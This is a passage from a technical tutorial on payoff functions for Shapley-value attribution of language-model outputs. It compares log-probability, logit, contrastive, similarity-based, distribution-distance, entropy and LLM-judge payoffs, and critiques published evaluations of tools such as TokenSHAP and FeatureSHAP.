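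Credit for wording helps explain why a model's output no longer fits a required format. For questions about content, an analyst needs the meaning payoff alone, but computing it requires many sampled answers and a way to decide which ones mean the same thing. Similarity payoffs approximate it with less computation. Monteiro Paes and colleagues, among others, have measured how closely credits from the two kinds of payoff agree, and their results belong with the other experimental comparisons.

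### When the answer gives itself away

In the "Lyon, France" example, the fact gets 5.99 for "Lyon" and −0.02 for "France". Teacher forcing has already put "Lyon," before "France", so the model gives "France" a high probability even without the fact. But the model could only have reached "France" through the fact, so someone who reads only the "France" column will wrongly conclude that the prompt did not affect that token.

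This does not affect the credit for the whole answer. The product of the token probabilities is the correct probability of the complete text, so the fact's 6.22 is right however it is spread over the tokens. Teacher forcing moves credit toward the first token that reveals the content. It also affects the table about Dave. The −0.45 of "Dave" for "cooking" is the name's effect on cooking as the last item of a list that already contains golf and hiking, not its effect on whether the model would mention cooking at all.

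Nguyen illustrates a related mistake with the translation of "The dog is black" into "Le chien est noir". An attribution method that can credit every earlier token gives much of the credit to "Le chien est", because these words help predict "noir". If the question is which English word accounts for "noir", the answer should be "black". The self-attribution fallacy, as Nguyen calls it, is to treat credit on the answer's own tokens as an explanation of what the prompt did. For example, a developer may find an invented fact in a summary and see that most of the credit for it falls on the words just before it. The developer may then conclude that the source document played no part, although the attribution did not test this.

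To avoid such confusion, Nguyen proposes that anyone who publishes an attribution should specify five things, which together form an "Attribution Contract":

- the score that the attribution divides, such as a probability or its logarithm
- what stays fixed during the computation
- the output to explain, such as one token or a whole answer
- the process by which the model generates it
- the features that can receive credit

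The log-probability payoff is log p(y | x_S), where y is the whole target answer and its tokens stay fixed. The model generates the answer one token at a time, and only players in the prompt can receive credit. This specification does not separately state the reference or what replaces absent words. Both can change the ranking of the players, so an analyst should state them as well.

Nguyen tested how much these choices matter using OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model, with 120 factual questions and answers of at most 16 tokens. The study used Integrated Gradients rather than Shapley values, so it did not remove words or form coalitions. Integrated Gradients sets the numbers that represent the tokens to zero, moves them to their real values in small steps, and adds up how strongly the score responds to each token along the way.

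When all earlier tokens could receive credit, the answer's own tokens got 29% of it on average, ignoring sign. The question got 25%, the system prompt (the standing instructions before the question) got 10%, and the tokens that mark the structure of the chat got the remaining 36%. Nguyen then held the answer's tokens fixed and gave credit only to the prompt. The old and new rankings of the prompt tokens had a rank correlation of 0.63, and on average only a little over half of the top five tokens stayed the same.

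The distinction carries over to Shapley values, but these percentages don't. In Shapley attribution with teacher forcing, the answer's tokens are not players and cannot receive credit. They remain in the text, though, and can leave little for the prompt to explain in the later columns of a table. Nguyen classes Captum with the tools that do give credit to the answer's tokens, but Captum's current code returns credits only for the prompt.

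This problem is at its worst with models that write out their reasoning before they answer. If r is the reasoning, the probability of the answer is a sum over everything the model might have thought:

$$p(y \mid x_S) = \sum_r p(r \mid x_S)\, p(y \mid x_S, r)$$

Nobody can compute this sum exactly. Keeping the original reasoning fixed is easy, but that reasoning often ends with the answer, which makes the answer nearly certain under any partial prompt and leaves almost no credit to divide. Turning the reasoning off makes the scores easy to compute, but they then describe a model that behaves differently from the one people use. The reasoning and the answer can also be scored together as one text, but most of the credit will then concern how the model phrased its reasoning. Cohen-Wang and colleagues instead treat the sentences or tokens of the reasoning, along with those of any supplied context,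 as parts that can receive credit, and measure which of them the final response depends on.

### Probability, log probability and logit

Taking the logarithm of the probability keeps the partial prompts in the same order but changes the differences between their payoffs. Shapley values are averages of these differences, so changing the scale can reverse the ranking of the players, as in the following invented example.

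A prompt asks for a secret word. Player 1 is a hint that the word is a fruit, player 2 is the key to a cipher, and player 3 is the word written in that cipher. The key and the coded word are each useless alone, but together they are nearly enough to find the word. With the hint and the coded word, the model can make a good guess from the number and pattern of the letters.

| Players present | Probability of the target answer | Natural log |
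|---|---|---|
| None, key only, or coded word only | 0.0001 | −9.21 |
| Hint only, or hint and key | 0.01 | −4.61 |
| Hint and coded word | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| Key and coded word | 0.9 | −0.11 |
| All three | 0.95 | −0.05 |

If the payoff is the probability, the hint's Shapley value, with the usual weights for three players, is

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(0.0099) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.0099) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.4999) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.05) = 0.105$$

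and if the payoff is the log probability, it is

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(4.61) + \tfrac{1}{6}(4.61) + \tfrac{1}{6}(8.52) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.05) = 3.74$$

In both lines, the terms are for the hint joining no other player, the key, the coded word, and both, in that order. The next table gives the results for all three players and adds a third scale, the logit, log(p/(1 − p)), which is the log-odds of giving the target answer rather than any other.

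| Payoff | Hint | Key | Coded word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.105 (11%) | 0.300 (32%) | 0.545 (57%) |
| Log probability | 3.74 (41%) | 1.73 (19%) | 3.69 (40%) |
| Logit | 4.09 (34%) | 2.88 (24%) | 5.18 (43%) |

The hint ranks last on the probability scale, second on the logit scale and first on the log scale, with the same model and the same eight prompts. It ranks higher on the log and logit scales because of the prompts without the coded word, where it raises the probability from 0.0001 to 0.01. This step is a fiftieth of the step from 0.5 to 0.95 on the probability scale, but seven times as large on the log scale. When the other two players are present, the hint adds only 0.05 on either of these two scales.

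So the log scale can give a lot of credit for changes in the probability of an answer that the model would almost never give. A rise from one in a billion to one in a million counts slightly more than a rise from one in a thousand to 95%. An analyst who wants to know what makes an answer common in practice might prefer the plain probability for this reason.

For long answers, however, the plain probability is nearly useless. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of about 74% under the complete prompt, the whole text has a probability of about one in ten trillion. Suppose that every incomplete prompt lowers the log probability by at least 5. Each then has less than 1% of the complete prompt's payoff, so nearly all of the payoff is added when the last player joins. Every player is last equally often, so all of them get almost equal credit, whether removing them lowers the log probability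 by 5 or by 50. Probabilities also multiply, so credits for single tokens no longer sum to the credit for the answer, which is another good reason for Captum's default.

The logit behaves like the log scale for small probabilities but also stretches differences near certainty. A rise from 95% to 99.9% is an increase of 0.05 on the log scale and 3.96 on the logit scale. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the logit because it can take any real value, which suits methods like ContextCite that predict the effect of removing several parts by adding up their scores. The SHAP library returns a log-odds score for each token of the target, but these scores do not sum to the log-odds of the whole answer, because the log-odds of a product of probabilities is not the sum of their log-odds.

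Nguyen's study also measured how much the scale matters on real questions. It compared three scores for the same generated token: its probability, its log probability, and the raw score (or logit) from which the model computes the probability. The rankings of the prompt tokens correlated at 0.57 between raw score and log probability, 0.62 between raw score and probability, and 0.47 between log probability and probability.

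The reason resembles the one in the cipher example. At any input, the probability's sensitivity equals the log probability's sensitivity multiplied by p, so steps where the token is unlikely contribute little on the probability scale. But part of the disagreement may be numerical error. Integrated Gradients credits should sum to the change in the raw score, but in a test on 60 of the questions, the median gap was 47% of that change even with 200 steps. Shapley values computed from complete orderings have no such gap. The choice of scale also matters less when no probability is extreme, which may be why Mohammadi's word rankings for the flight question hardly changed between the probability of "A" and its logarithm.

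### Why this answer and not that one

A log probability compares the target answer with everything else the model could have written. The question is often narrower, such as why the model chose Flight A over Flight B. Yin and Neubig (2022) argue in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* that this narrower question suits language models better, because a single token reflects many decisions at once.

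GPT-2 continues the prompt "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". An ordinary explanation usually gives the most credit to "from", since it calls for a verb ending in "-ing". This is true but not very informative. When the question is why the model predicted "barking" instead of "crying", the credit goes to "dog", and when the alternative is "walking", it goes to "stop".

Yin and Neubig compute these credits by erasing one token at a time and by two gradient methods, not with Shapley values. Their idea carries over by choosing log-odds between two answers a and b as the payoff:

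$$v(S) = \log p(a \mid x_S) - \log p(b \mid x_S)$$

By additivity, a player's credit is its credit for answer a minus its credit for answer b, so anything that makes both answers more likely by the same factor cancels out.

In the example about Maria, if the payoff compares "Lyon" with "Paris", the one-word instruction would lose most or all of its credit, because it makes any one-word city more likely. The instruction would receive most of the credit if the payoff instead compared "Lyon" with "Maria was born in Lyon." The choice of alternative therefore determines what the attribution explains, and an alternative that the model would never have written gives an explanation of little interest.

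Yin and Neubig tested the approach on pairs of sentences in which one known word decides what is grammatical. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" rules out "herself". For both GPT-2 and the similar GPT-Neo, contrastive explanations generally gave the deciding word more weight than ordinary explanations did. The ordinary ones did not always beat random numbers. For most methods, the advantage grew with the distance between the deciding word and the predicted one. In a separate study, contrastive explanations also helped people predict which of two words the model would favour. These models are small and old, and grammar is an unusually clean test because the right explanation is known, so the results don't measure how well contrastive credits work for a chatbot's advice.

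Log-odds would also help with the film reviews. The credits there show that the four samples made "Positive" less likely, but not which tokens became more likely. Three of the samples are labeled "Negative", so they may have shifted probability to that label. Or they may have shifted it to an irrelevant token, such as "positive" in lower case, in which case the log-odds of "Positive" over "Negative" could have stayed the same or risen.

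### Which models supply the probabilities

Teacher forcing requires the probability of a supplied text given an altered prompt. Analysts can obtain this for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. vLLM, open-source software for running such models, can return the log probability of every token in a submitted text. The analyst appends the target answer to the altered prompt, submits the combined text and adds up the log probabilities of the answer's tokens. For log-odds between short answers such as "A" and "B", vLLM can also return the log probabilities of up to 128 tokens chosen by the analyst.

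Most leading closed models offer much less as of late 2026. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can request log probabilities only with reasoning switched off, which is possible for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Even when log probabilities are available, they are for tokens the model has just generated, not for an answer the analyst supplies. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers found that several models from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 returned the chosen token's log probability but often failed with a server error when asked for two or more alternatives.

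According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the company's interface for software written for OpenAI's models ignores requests for log probabilities and always leaves that field of the response empty. Google announced log probabilities for the chosen token and its top alternatives in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025). A year later, the developer J_Kvt reported on Google's forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, that newer models no longer returned them, and was told this was intended.

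Older models that give better access to probabilities are also being retired. OpenAI's base models davinci-002 and babbage-002 continue a text instead of chatting, and their interface could return the probabilities of text included in the request. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gave September 28, 2026 as their shutdown date.

A list of top alternatives is enough for some one-token answers. It tends to fail on the incomplete prompts needed to compute Shapley values, because removing half the words can easily push the target token off the list. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* mentions the cruder fallback of recording only whether the target is still the model's top choice. This misses any change in probability that doesn't affect whether the target ranks first.

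SHAP has a different substitute for models that return only text. The model generates a new answer from the partial prompt. A second model, whose probabilities are available, then takes that answer as input and scores the target by teacher forcing. The resulting credits depend partly on the second model's probabilities and, as with a similarity payoff, on a newly generated answer.

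## Similarity between generated answers as payoff

The similarity payoff requires only text from the model. For each coalition S, a similarity function compares the answer that the model writes from the partial prompt, y_S, with the target answer, y:

$$v(S) = \mathrm{sim}(y_S, y)$$

If the answer changes from "Lyon" to "Oslo" when a document is missing, the similarity falls, and the document earns credit for the difference.

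A similarity payoff works with closed models that return no usable log probabilities, because the model only has to answer prompts normally. It also works with models that reason before they answer, because the model can reason afresh about each partial prompt and the analyst compares only the final answers.

Similarity between answers can also be the payoff when the players are tools or objects in a picture. *AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) explains the answers of agents, which are language models that can call outside tools such as a calculator or a stock-price service. The players are the tools, and a coalition is the set of tools the agent may use. *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (Goldshmidt, 2025) treats the objects in a picture as players. The method masks some of them, asks the model the same question about the altered picture and compares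 the answers.

The drawback is that the model has to generate every new answer token by token, whereas teacher forcing can score all the tokens of a known answer in a single pass. For two small models, Monteiro Paes and colleagues stop each new answer at 1.5 times the length of the target, which limits the computation but can cut off an answer before it reaches its main point. They also use greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step, so a prompt normally produces the same answer every time. If the model samples its tokens instead, v(S) varies from run to run.

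With greedy decoding, the similarity payoff changes only when the most likely answer changes. Suppose one document raises the probability of "Lyon" from 55% to 95%, and the remaining probability belongs to "Oslo". The model answers "Lyon" either way, so the document adds nothing to the payoff. Another document that raises the probability of "Lyon" from 45% to 55% changes the answer, so it is credited with the full difference in similarity between the two answers. The log-probability payoff would credit the first document with 0.55 and the second with 0.20.

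### Measures of similarity

The oldest of the usual measures compares word counts. TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) represents a text as a list of numbers, one for each word in the vocabulary. Each number is the word's count in the text multiplied by a weight, which is larger for words that occur in few texts of some collection. A simple version of the weight is ln(N/d), where N is the number of texts in the collection and d is the number that contain the word. The similarity of two lists a and b is their cosine:

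$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity between the TF-IDF vectors of two texts is 1 if the texts use the same words in the same proportions, in any order, and 0 if they have no words in common. TF-IDF weights each word by how rare it is in a collection of texts, and an analyst may use the generated answers as that collection. A coalition's payoff then depends slightly on which other coalitions the analyst ran.

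Sentence embeddings also turn each answer into a list of numbers, but a trained model produces the list and gives texts with similar meanings similar lists. "Birthplace" and "born" can therefore count as similar even though they are different words. The payoff is again the cosine. Because one list represents the whole answer, a wrong digit in a long answer may hardly change the score.

BERTScore compares the answers token by token. A language model gives each token an embedding that depends on the text around it, and every token is free to match whichever token of the other answer has the highest cosine with it. Let P be the mean of these best matches over the tokens of the new answer, and R the mean over the tokens of the target. The usual score is

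$$F = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Words that the new answer adds tend to lower P, and words of the target that it leaves out tend to lower R.

BARTScore measures how well a second language model can predict the target from the new answer. If q stands for the second model's probabilities, the version that Monteiro Paes and colleagues use is

$$v(S) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log q(y_t \mid y_S, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

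This is teacher forcing with a different model and with the new answer in place of the prompt. The SHAP library's substitute for models that return only text works in much the same way. The score depends on which answer is predicted from which. A new answer that contains the target plus an extra paragraph can still score well, because the target is easy to predict from it, but one that omits a detail of the target will usually score worse.

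The last measure uses a natural language inference model, which estimates the probability that one text entails another, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. Monteiro Paes and colleagues take the log-odds of entailment with the target as the premise and the new answer as the conclusion. When entailment is measured only in this direction, vague answers score very highly. For example, "Maria was born in Lyon, France" entails "Maria was born in France", even though the second sentence omits the city.

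In their experiments, they therefore run the model in both directions, take the geometric mean of the two probabilities and convert it to log-odds. Suppose the target entails the vague answer with probability 95%, and the vague answer entails the target with probability 5%. The geometric mean is about 22%, which gives log-odds of −1.3, compared with 2.9 for the first direction alone.

In *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, Vitale, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compare generated programs using CodeBLEU, a measure designed for code that combines overlap in short token sequences, syntax and data flow. They considered recording only whether a program passes its tests, but that payoff leaves nothing to attribute if the original program and the altered one both fail. Requiring an exact match would treat two correct programs with different variable names as completely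 different. CodeBLEU avoids both problems, but two programs that differ only in "<" and "<=" would presumably get nearly the maximum score, even though one of them may be wrong.

### A paraphrase and a negation

Suppose the target is "Maria was born in Lyon." and four partial prompts produce the answers in this table. The first column of scores uses plain word counts, and the second uses TF-IDF weights computed from the target and the four answers.

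| New answer | Agrees with the target? | Cosine of word counts | Cosine with TF-IDF weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Lyon is her birthplace." | Yes | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| "Maria was not born in Lyon." | No | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| "Maria was born in Oslo." | No | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| "I don't know where Maria was born." | No | 0.51 | 0.06 |

With plain counts, the paraphrase ranks last, although it is the only answer that agrees with the target. It has one of the target's five words, and the negated answer has all five. With the weights, the admission of ignorance ranks last, because most of its words occur in no other answer and greatly lower its score. But "birthplace" also lowers the paraphrase's score, and the negated answer still scores about four times as high as the paraphrase.

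Errors like these distort the credit each player receives. Suppose the players are the fact that Maria was born in Lyon and an instruction to begin the answer with "Maria was born in". With both, the model writes "Maria was born in Lyon", and the payoff from plain word counts is 1. With only the instruction, it writes "Maria was born in Oslo", for a payoff of 0.80. With only the fact, it writes "Lyon is her birthplace" (0.22), and with neither, "Oslo is her birthplace" (0). The Shapley value of the fact is (0.22 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.21, and that of the instruction is 0.79.

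The instruction therefore gets almost four fifths of the credit for an answer about where someone was born. In the first example about Maria, an instruction on format got only 11% under the similarity payoff, because the similarity scores there depended mainly on content. A payoff of 1 for any answer naming Lyon and 0 for any other would give the fact all the credit here.

An inference model should come close to that, since it can recognise a negation and a paraphrase. It can still fail in other ways. For example, it may give "Lyon is her birthplace" a low entailment score because nothing in the sentence identifies "her" as Maria. BERTScore will probably rate the paraphrase much higher than word counts do, but it is likely to rate the negated answer very highly too, because every word of the target has an almost perfect match there and only "not" is left over. With sentence embeddings, the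 effect of "not" depends on the embedding model. It's worth testing a few such pairs from the task before computing thousands of payoffs.

### TokenSHAP and the random-word test

Horovicz and Goldshmidt's TokenSHAP (2024), an early example of a similarity payoff for whole prompts, compares answers by the cosine similarity of their TF-IDF vectors. It estimates Shapley values from a sample of coalitions.

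To test TokenSHAP, Horovicz and Goldshmidt inserted random words into prompts and measured how much more importance the original words received, on average, than the inserted ones. The difference was 0.033 for TokenSHAP, 0.019 for a language model prompted to rate the words, and 0.017 for random scores.

Random scores contain no information about the words, so their difference should be close to zero in a large enough test. The 0.017 may therefore show roughly how far chance alone can move the result, and TokenSHAP's lead over the random scores is about the same size. The test is thus weak evidence that the method can tell relevant words from irrelevant ones, and no evidence for TF-IDF in particular, because it varied the whole method rather than just the similarity measure. An inserted word can also change the answer, in which case it deserves some credit.

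Vitale and colleagues ran a larger test that addresses this last problem. They inserted sentences such as "Zebras navigate labyrinthine caves using sonar echoes that humans cannot perceive" into requests to write or summarise Python code. They kept only the cases where the model's output stayed exactly the same, which left 127 to 395 cases for each combination of task and model. The models were GPT-4.1-nano and three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, all now dated.

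TokenSHAP gave the inserted text an average of 4% to 10% of the credit, depending on the task and model, compared with 16% to 19% for random scores. This is much better evidence that TokenSHAP's scores are meaningful than the original test was. Vitale and colleagues' own method, FeatureSHAP, gave the inserted text only 1% to 5%. FeatureSHAP builds on TokenSHAP but uses larger players, such as a requirement or a block of code, and it replaces TF-IDF with CodeBLEU for programs and BERTScore for summaries. Because the players and the payoff changed together, we can't tell from this comparison which change helped.

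The selection of cases may also favour FeatureSHAP. In every case, removing the whole zebra sentence from the complete prompt leaves the output unchanged, so the sentence's leave-one-out effect is zero by construction. Vitale and colleagues mention computing exact Shapley values, but also a setting that takes less computation because it runs only the "essential" combinations. In AgentSHAP, which belongs to the same software library as TokenSHAP, that setting runs only the combinations with a single player removed. If FeatureSHAP does the same, it will almost automatically give the sentence a score near zero. TokenSHAP has no such advantage, because it removes the sentence one token at a time, and nobody checked that the output stays the same for each of the resulting prompts.

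In a second test, the inserted text came from another request in the same collection, so it looked much more like a real instruction. TokenSHAP gave it 5% to 12% of the credit, and FeatureSHAP gave it 1% to 4%. GPT-5-mini gave it 1% to 3%, estimating each part's importance from the prompt and output without running the explained model on partial prompts. It could do well just by identifying the part that looked out of place, so a method can pass this kind of test without measuring how the explained model behaves.

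Later tools related to TokenSHAP have mostly moved away from word counts. Goldshmidt uses the cosine of embeddings from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, and Horovicz uses text-embedding-3-large, explicitly to capture meaning instead of word overlap. Embeddings are a clear improvement for most questions about content, because word counts handle paraphrases poorly. Word counts are still reasonable when the exact wording matters, for instance when the answer has to repeat a legal clause.

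### Reading a score with a maximum

If the analyst reuses the stored target instead of generating the answer again, the complete prompt has a payoff of 1 under cosine similarity or BERTScore, because the target is compared with itself. Its payoff varies under the other two measures. Under BARTScore, it is the second model's average log probability of repeating the target, which is below zero. Under log-odds of entailment, it is the large value that the inference model assigns to the target entailing itself.

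The reference's payoff, v(∅), is rarely 0. Two answers in the same language usually share some words, and embeddings of two texts on the same topic tend to have a clearly positive cosine similarity. If the question stays in every partial prompt, even a useless answer may repeat half of it. By efficiency, the players' credits sum to 1 − v(∅), so they sum to 0.3 when the reference scores 0.7.

Goldshmidt's experiments suggest that similarity can stay high even when the most influential object in a picture is masked. GPT-4o wrote a question about one particular object in each picture, and the method then ranked the objects by their Shapley values for the model's answer. Masking the top-ranked object lowered the similarity by 21 to 30, depending on the model and the shape of the mask. These figures are presumably in hundredths of the cosine, in which case the new answers still had a similarity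 of 0.7 to 0.8 to the originals.

Much of that drop may have little to do with the question, because a larger drop can simply mean that the mask hid more of the picture. Masking the largest object lowered the similarity by 24, although the question was about that object in only 23% of cases. For GPT-4o, covering objects with full rectangles lowered the similarity more than using masks that kept neighbouring objects visible (30 against 28), but the top-ranked object was then the right one less often (53% against 61%).

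A high reference makes trivial differences take up more of the payoff range, though it doesn't by itself distort any player's share. If rewording an answer lowers the similarity by 0.05, rewording accounts for a twentieth of the total when payoffs run from 0 to 1, and a sixth when they run from 0.7 to 1.

Some tools rescale their scores, which hides the size of the total. According to Vitale and colleagues, TokenSHAP's scores for a prompt always sum to 1. For example, a model may answer "Paris" to the question about France's capital with or without the encyclopedia article on France, with the article changing only the wording and raising the similarity from 0.98 to 1. The article's Shapley value is 0.02, but rescaling raises it to 1, the same score as an article without which the model could not have answered. It is better to publish the unscaled values, or at least v(∅), alongside the shares.

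The payoff also stops rising once the generated answer matches the target. If one document is enough to produce the target word for word, adding a second document that supports it doesn't raise the payoff, even if it makes the target much more probable. Two documents that are each sufficient still split the credit equally, but a document that only strengthens an answer the model would give anyway gets no credit, as if it were irrelevant.

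This saturation is least severe with the log-odds of entailment, which have no upper limit. But like any logit, they magnify small differences in probability near certainty, so two answers that both almost certainly mean the same as the target can have quite different payoffs.

### What a positive value means

A positive Shapley value means that a player tends to make the answer more like the one the model gave to the complete prompt, whether or not that answer is favourable. If a model rejects a loan application and the applicant's income receives a value of 0.4, the income helped to keep the answer a rejection. If the model had approved the loan, the same value would mean that the income helped to keep the answer an approval. A reader who sees a bar chart of the values without the answer can easily think the income contributed to approval when it contributed to rejection.

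A lower similarity score does not show how the answer changed. Removing the applicant's income from the prompt might lead to an approval, a request for more documents or a rejection with different reasons, and all three could be equally similar to the original answer. Finding out what pushed the model toward approval requires a payoff that measures approval, such as the log-odds of "approve" over "reject".

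Similarity to the target is also different from quality. Horovicz tested AgentSHAP by removing the tool with the highest value and measuring the "quality drop", which averaged 0.67, compared with 0.05 for the tool with the lowest value. The drop is the loss of similarity to the original answer, so a better answer that was equally dissimilar would produce the same drop. The method always uses the similarity after removing each tool as one of the payoffs for estimating the values, so the test mainly confirms that a tool with a high value has a large leave-one-out effect.

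For one prompt, "Calculate (5+6)*3", the calculator had the highest Shapley value in every run, between 0.74 and 0.98. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, which could very likely get 33 without the calculator. If it did, the calculator's credit came from a change in the wording of the answer, and a developer would be wrong to conclude that the agent needs a calculator for such sums.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues include a similar case, with illustrative scores, in a diagram of their method. The question is where Beyoncé was born, and the target is "She was born and raised in Houston". The answer "She was born in Houston" gets 0.4, although it answers the question completely. In such a game, the words "and raised" would get a good deal of credit for a detail that isn't needed to answer the question.

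### Answers to broken prompts

Another partial prompt in that diagram leaves out the sentence about Houston. The model replies "Not in the context", which scores 0.01. This is the simple case, since the model could not find the answer and the payoff is close to zero.

When a question has lost half its words, chatbots often ask what the user meant, guess the rest of the question or comment on the odd formatting. The analyst has to score these replies on the same scale as real answers. In the table of answers about Maria, a reply that admits ignorance scores 0.51 just by repeating the words of the question, more than twice the score of a correct paraphrase. Inference models have a different problem with requests for clarification, because a question makes no claim that could follow from the target.

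Most prompts with many missing words lead the model to reply with some version of "Could you clarify?" These replies resemble one another, so the payoff hardly changes until the prompt becomes intelligible, and then it jumps. The word that completes the question in a given order gets the credit for the jump. Every word of the question completes it in some orders, so words such as "where" and "born" can end up with more credit than the fact that the answer came from. This correctly describes what the model needed in order to answer at all, but it is probably not what the analyst wanted to know.

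If the target is a request for clarification, the reference already produces something close to it. There is then almost no credit to divide, and a player that would have helped the model to answer can receive a negative value.

The usual remedy is to make fewer parts of the prompt removable. For question answering, Monteiro Paes and colleagues keep the question, the system prompt and the chat-formatting tokens in every version, and attribute the answer only to the supporting text. Vitale and colleagues remove whole requirements or blocks of code, which leaves the rest readable. AgentSHAP hardly has the problem, because removing a tool doesn't change the wording of the user's request. When the players must be single words, it helps to read a sample of the generated answers, including some from coalitions of only a few words, and count how many are answers at all.

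## Payoffs from the full output distribution, a judge or a task score

The log-probability and similarity payoffs both score a partial prompt by how well it reproduces the original answer. Other payoffs instead compare the probabilities of all possible answers, grade the new answer for quality, or check it against a known solution.

### Distance between two distributions

When a model has only a few possible answers, such as "yes" and "no", an analyst can read off the probability of each. Let P be these probabilities under the complete prompt and Q the probabilities under a partial prompt. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart they are:

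$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \ln \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

It is zero when P and Q are identical, and it grows without limit as Q gives less and less probability to an answer that is likely under P. Swapping P and Q changes the result. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) avoids both problems by comparing P and Q with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P \,\|\, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M)$$

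Its maximum is ln 2, or about 0.69, which it reaches when no answer is possible under both distributions.

*TabSHAP* builds its payoff on the JSD. One of its tasks is to predict from 14 fields of a table row whether a person earns more than $50,000. For each coalition, the method writes out the fields that are present, leaves out the others, and takes the ten most likely next tokens. It adds up the probabilities of tokens that mean the same class, such as "Yes" and "yes", and rescales the totals so that the classes sum to 1. The payoff is

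$$v(S) = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{JSD}(P \,\|\, P_S)}{\ln 2}$$

where P_S is the rescaled distribution for coalition S. The complete prompt has a payoff of 1.

The rescaling can hide how badly a partial prompt works. If the model assigns 1.5% probability to "yes", 0.5% to "no" and the remaining 98% to tokens that don't answer the question, the method records 75% for "yes" and 25% for "no", which makes the model appear fairly confident in "yes".

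The next table gives an invented example for one person. L1 is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities.

| Prompt | Probability of "yes" | KL divergence | L1 distance | *TabSHAP* payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 70% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Without education | 50% | 0.082 | 0.40 | 0.970 |
| Without age | 87% | 0.099 | 0.34 | 0.968 |

Education is a reason to answer "yes" here and age is a reason to answer "no", but removing either one lowers the payoff by about 0.03, because a distance measures only how far the distribution moved, not its direction. With the log probability of "yes" as the payoff, the leave-one-out effects would be 0.34 for education and −0.22 for age.

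As with the similarity payoff, a positive Shapley value means only that a field tends to bring the output closer to the original. *TabSHAP* discards the sign. It estimates each field's score as the average payoff of sampled coalitions with the field minus the average payoff of those without it, then subtracts the lowest score from every score and rescales the results to sum to 1. Scores of 0.30, 0 and −0.05 would become 87.5%, 12.5% and 0%. The second field made no difference but gets 12.5% of the credit, which violates the null player axiom.

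Losing the direction matters because a model can rely on the right evidence and draw the wrong conclusion from it. *TRACE* (2026) studies models that answer questions about sound recordings, and attributes the difference between their "yes" and "no" scores to parts of the recording. When the correct answer was "no", the relevant sound's net credit was slightly positive (+0.019), and only two of the five models had the expected negative sign. A distance would have shown that the sound was important, but not which answer it favored.

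### Which distance to use

*TabSHAP* compares the JSD, the KL divergence and the L1 distance on the income data and on a set of heart disease records. For each distance, it removes up to ten fields from a row, starting with the highest-ranked, and tracks the probability of the class the model originally predicted. It presents the results as curves, without summary numbers, and does not identify a best distance.

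Both tasks have only two classes, which limits how much the distances can differ. Each distance grows as the probability of "yes" moves away from its original value in either direction. They can still differ in how they space the partial prompts and in how they compare a rise with a fall. In the invented example, education has the larger effect by L1, but age has the larger effect by the other two. The test also doesn't fit these payoffs well, because a ranking scores better for lowering one class's probability, and removing an important field like age would raise that probability.

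The KL divergence has one advantage, which is a simple relation to the log-probability payoff. Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, analyse the payoff −D_KL(P‖P_S). When player i joins coalition S, its marginal contribution is

$$\sum_y P(y) \ln \frac{P_{S \cup \{i\}}(y)}{P_S(y)}$$

This is the average of the player's log-probability contributions to the possible answers, weighted by each answer's probability given the complete prompt. In the example, education adds 0.336 to the log probability of "yes" and subtracts 0.511 from that of "no". The weighted average is 0.7 × 0.336 − 0.3 × 0.511 = 0.082, which is the KL divergence in the table.

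Shapley values are additive, so the same relation holds for them. This suggests a way to use the KL payoff for free text, where there are too many possible answers to list. An analyst can sample several target answers from the complete prompt, compute the log-probability credits for each and average them. The average depends less on which answer the model happened to give, but it mixes answers that may contradict one another, so it explains the model's overall tendency better than it explains that particular answer.

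Watson and colleagues propose payoffs based on entropy, −Σ P(y) ln P(y), which measures how uncertain a distribution is. In their motivating example, one variable sets the expected outcome and another sets how widely outcomes vary around it. An explanation of the prediction gives the second variable no credit, although it determines how far to trust the prediction. In the income example, the entropy is 0.61 for the complete prompt, 0.69 without education and 0.39 without age, so education made the model more certain and age made it less certain. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (2026), which also uses entropy, observes that each payoff function answers a different question. Entropy payoffs show what made the model sure, even if it was sure of something false.

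### Grading a summary

A shop that summarises customer reviews may want to know which reviews made the summary useful, perhaps to reward their writers. In *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values*, Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2025) have a language model grade each summary. Similarity to the original summary does not measure how useful a summary is.

The experiment used Amazon reviews of 24 products, with two questions per product. For each question, the system retrieved the eight most relevant reviews, and GPT-4o wrote a summary from every non-empty subset of them, 255 in all. GPT-4o graded each summary from 0 to 10 for "information coverage", meaning how clearly and richly it described the product on the topic of the question. Because grades for the same summary can vary, the payoff was the average of four grades. Computing exact Shapley values cost about $1.30 per question.

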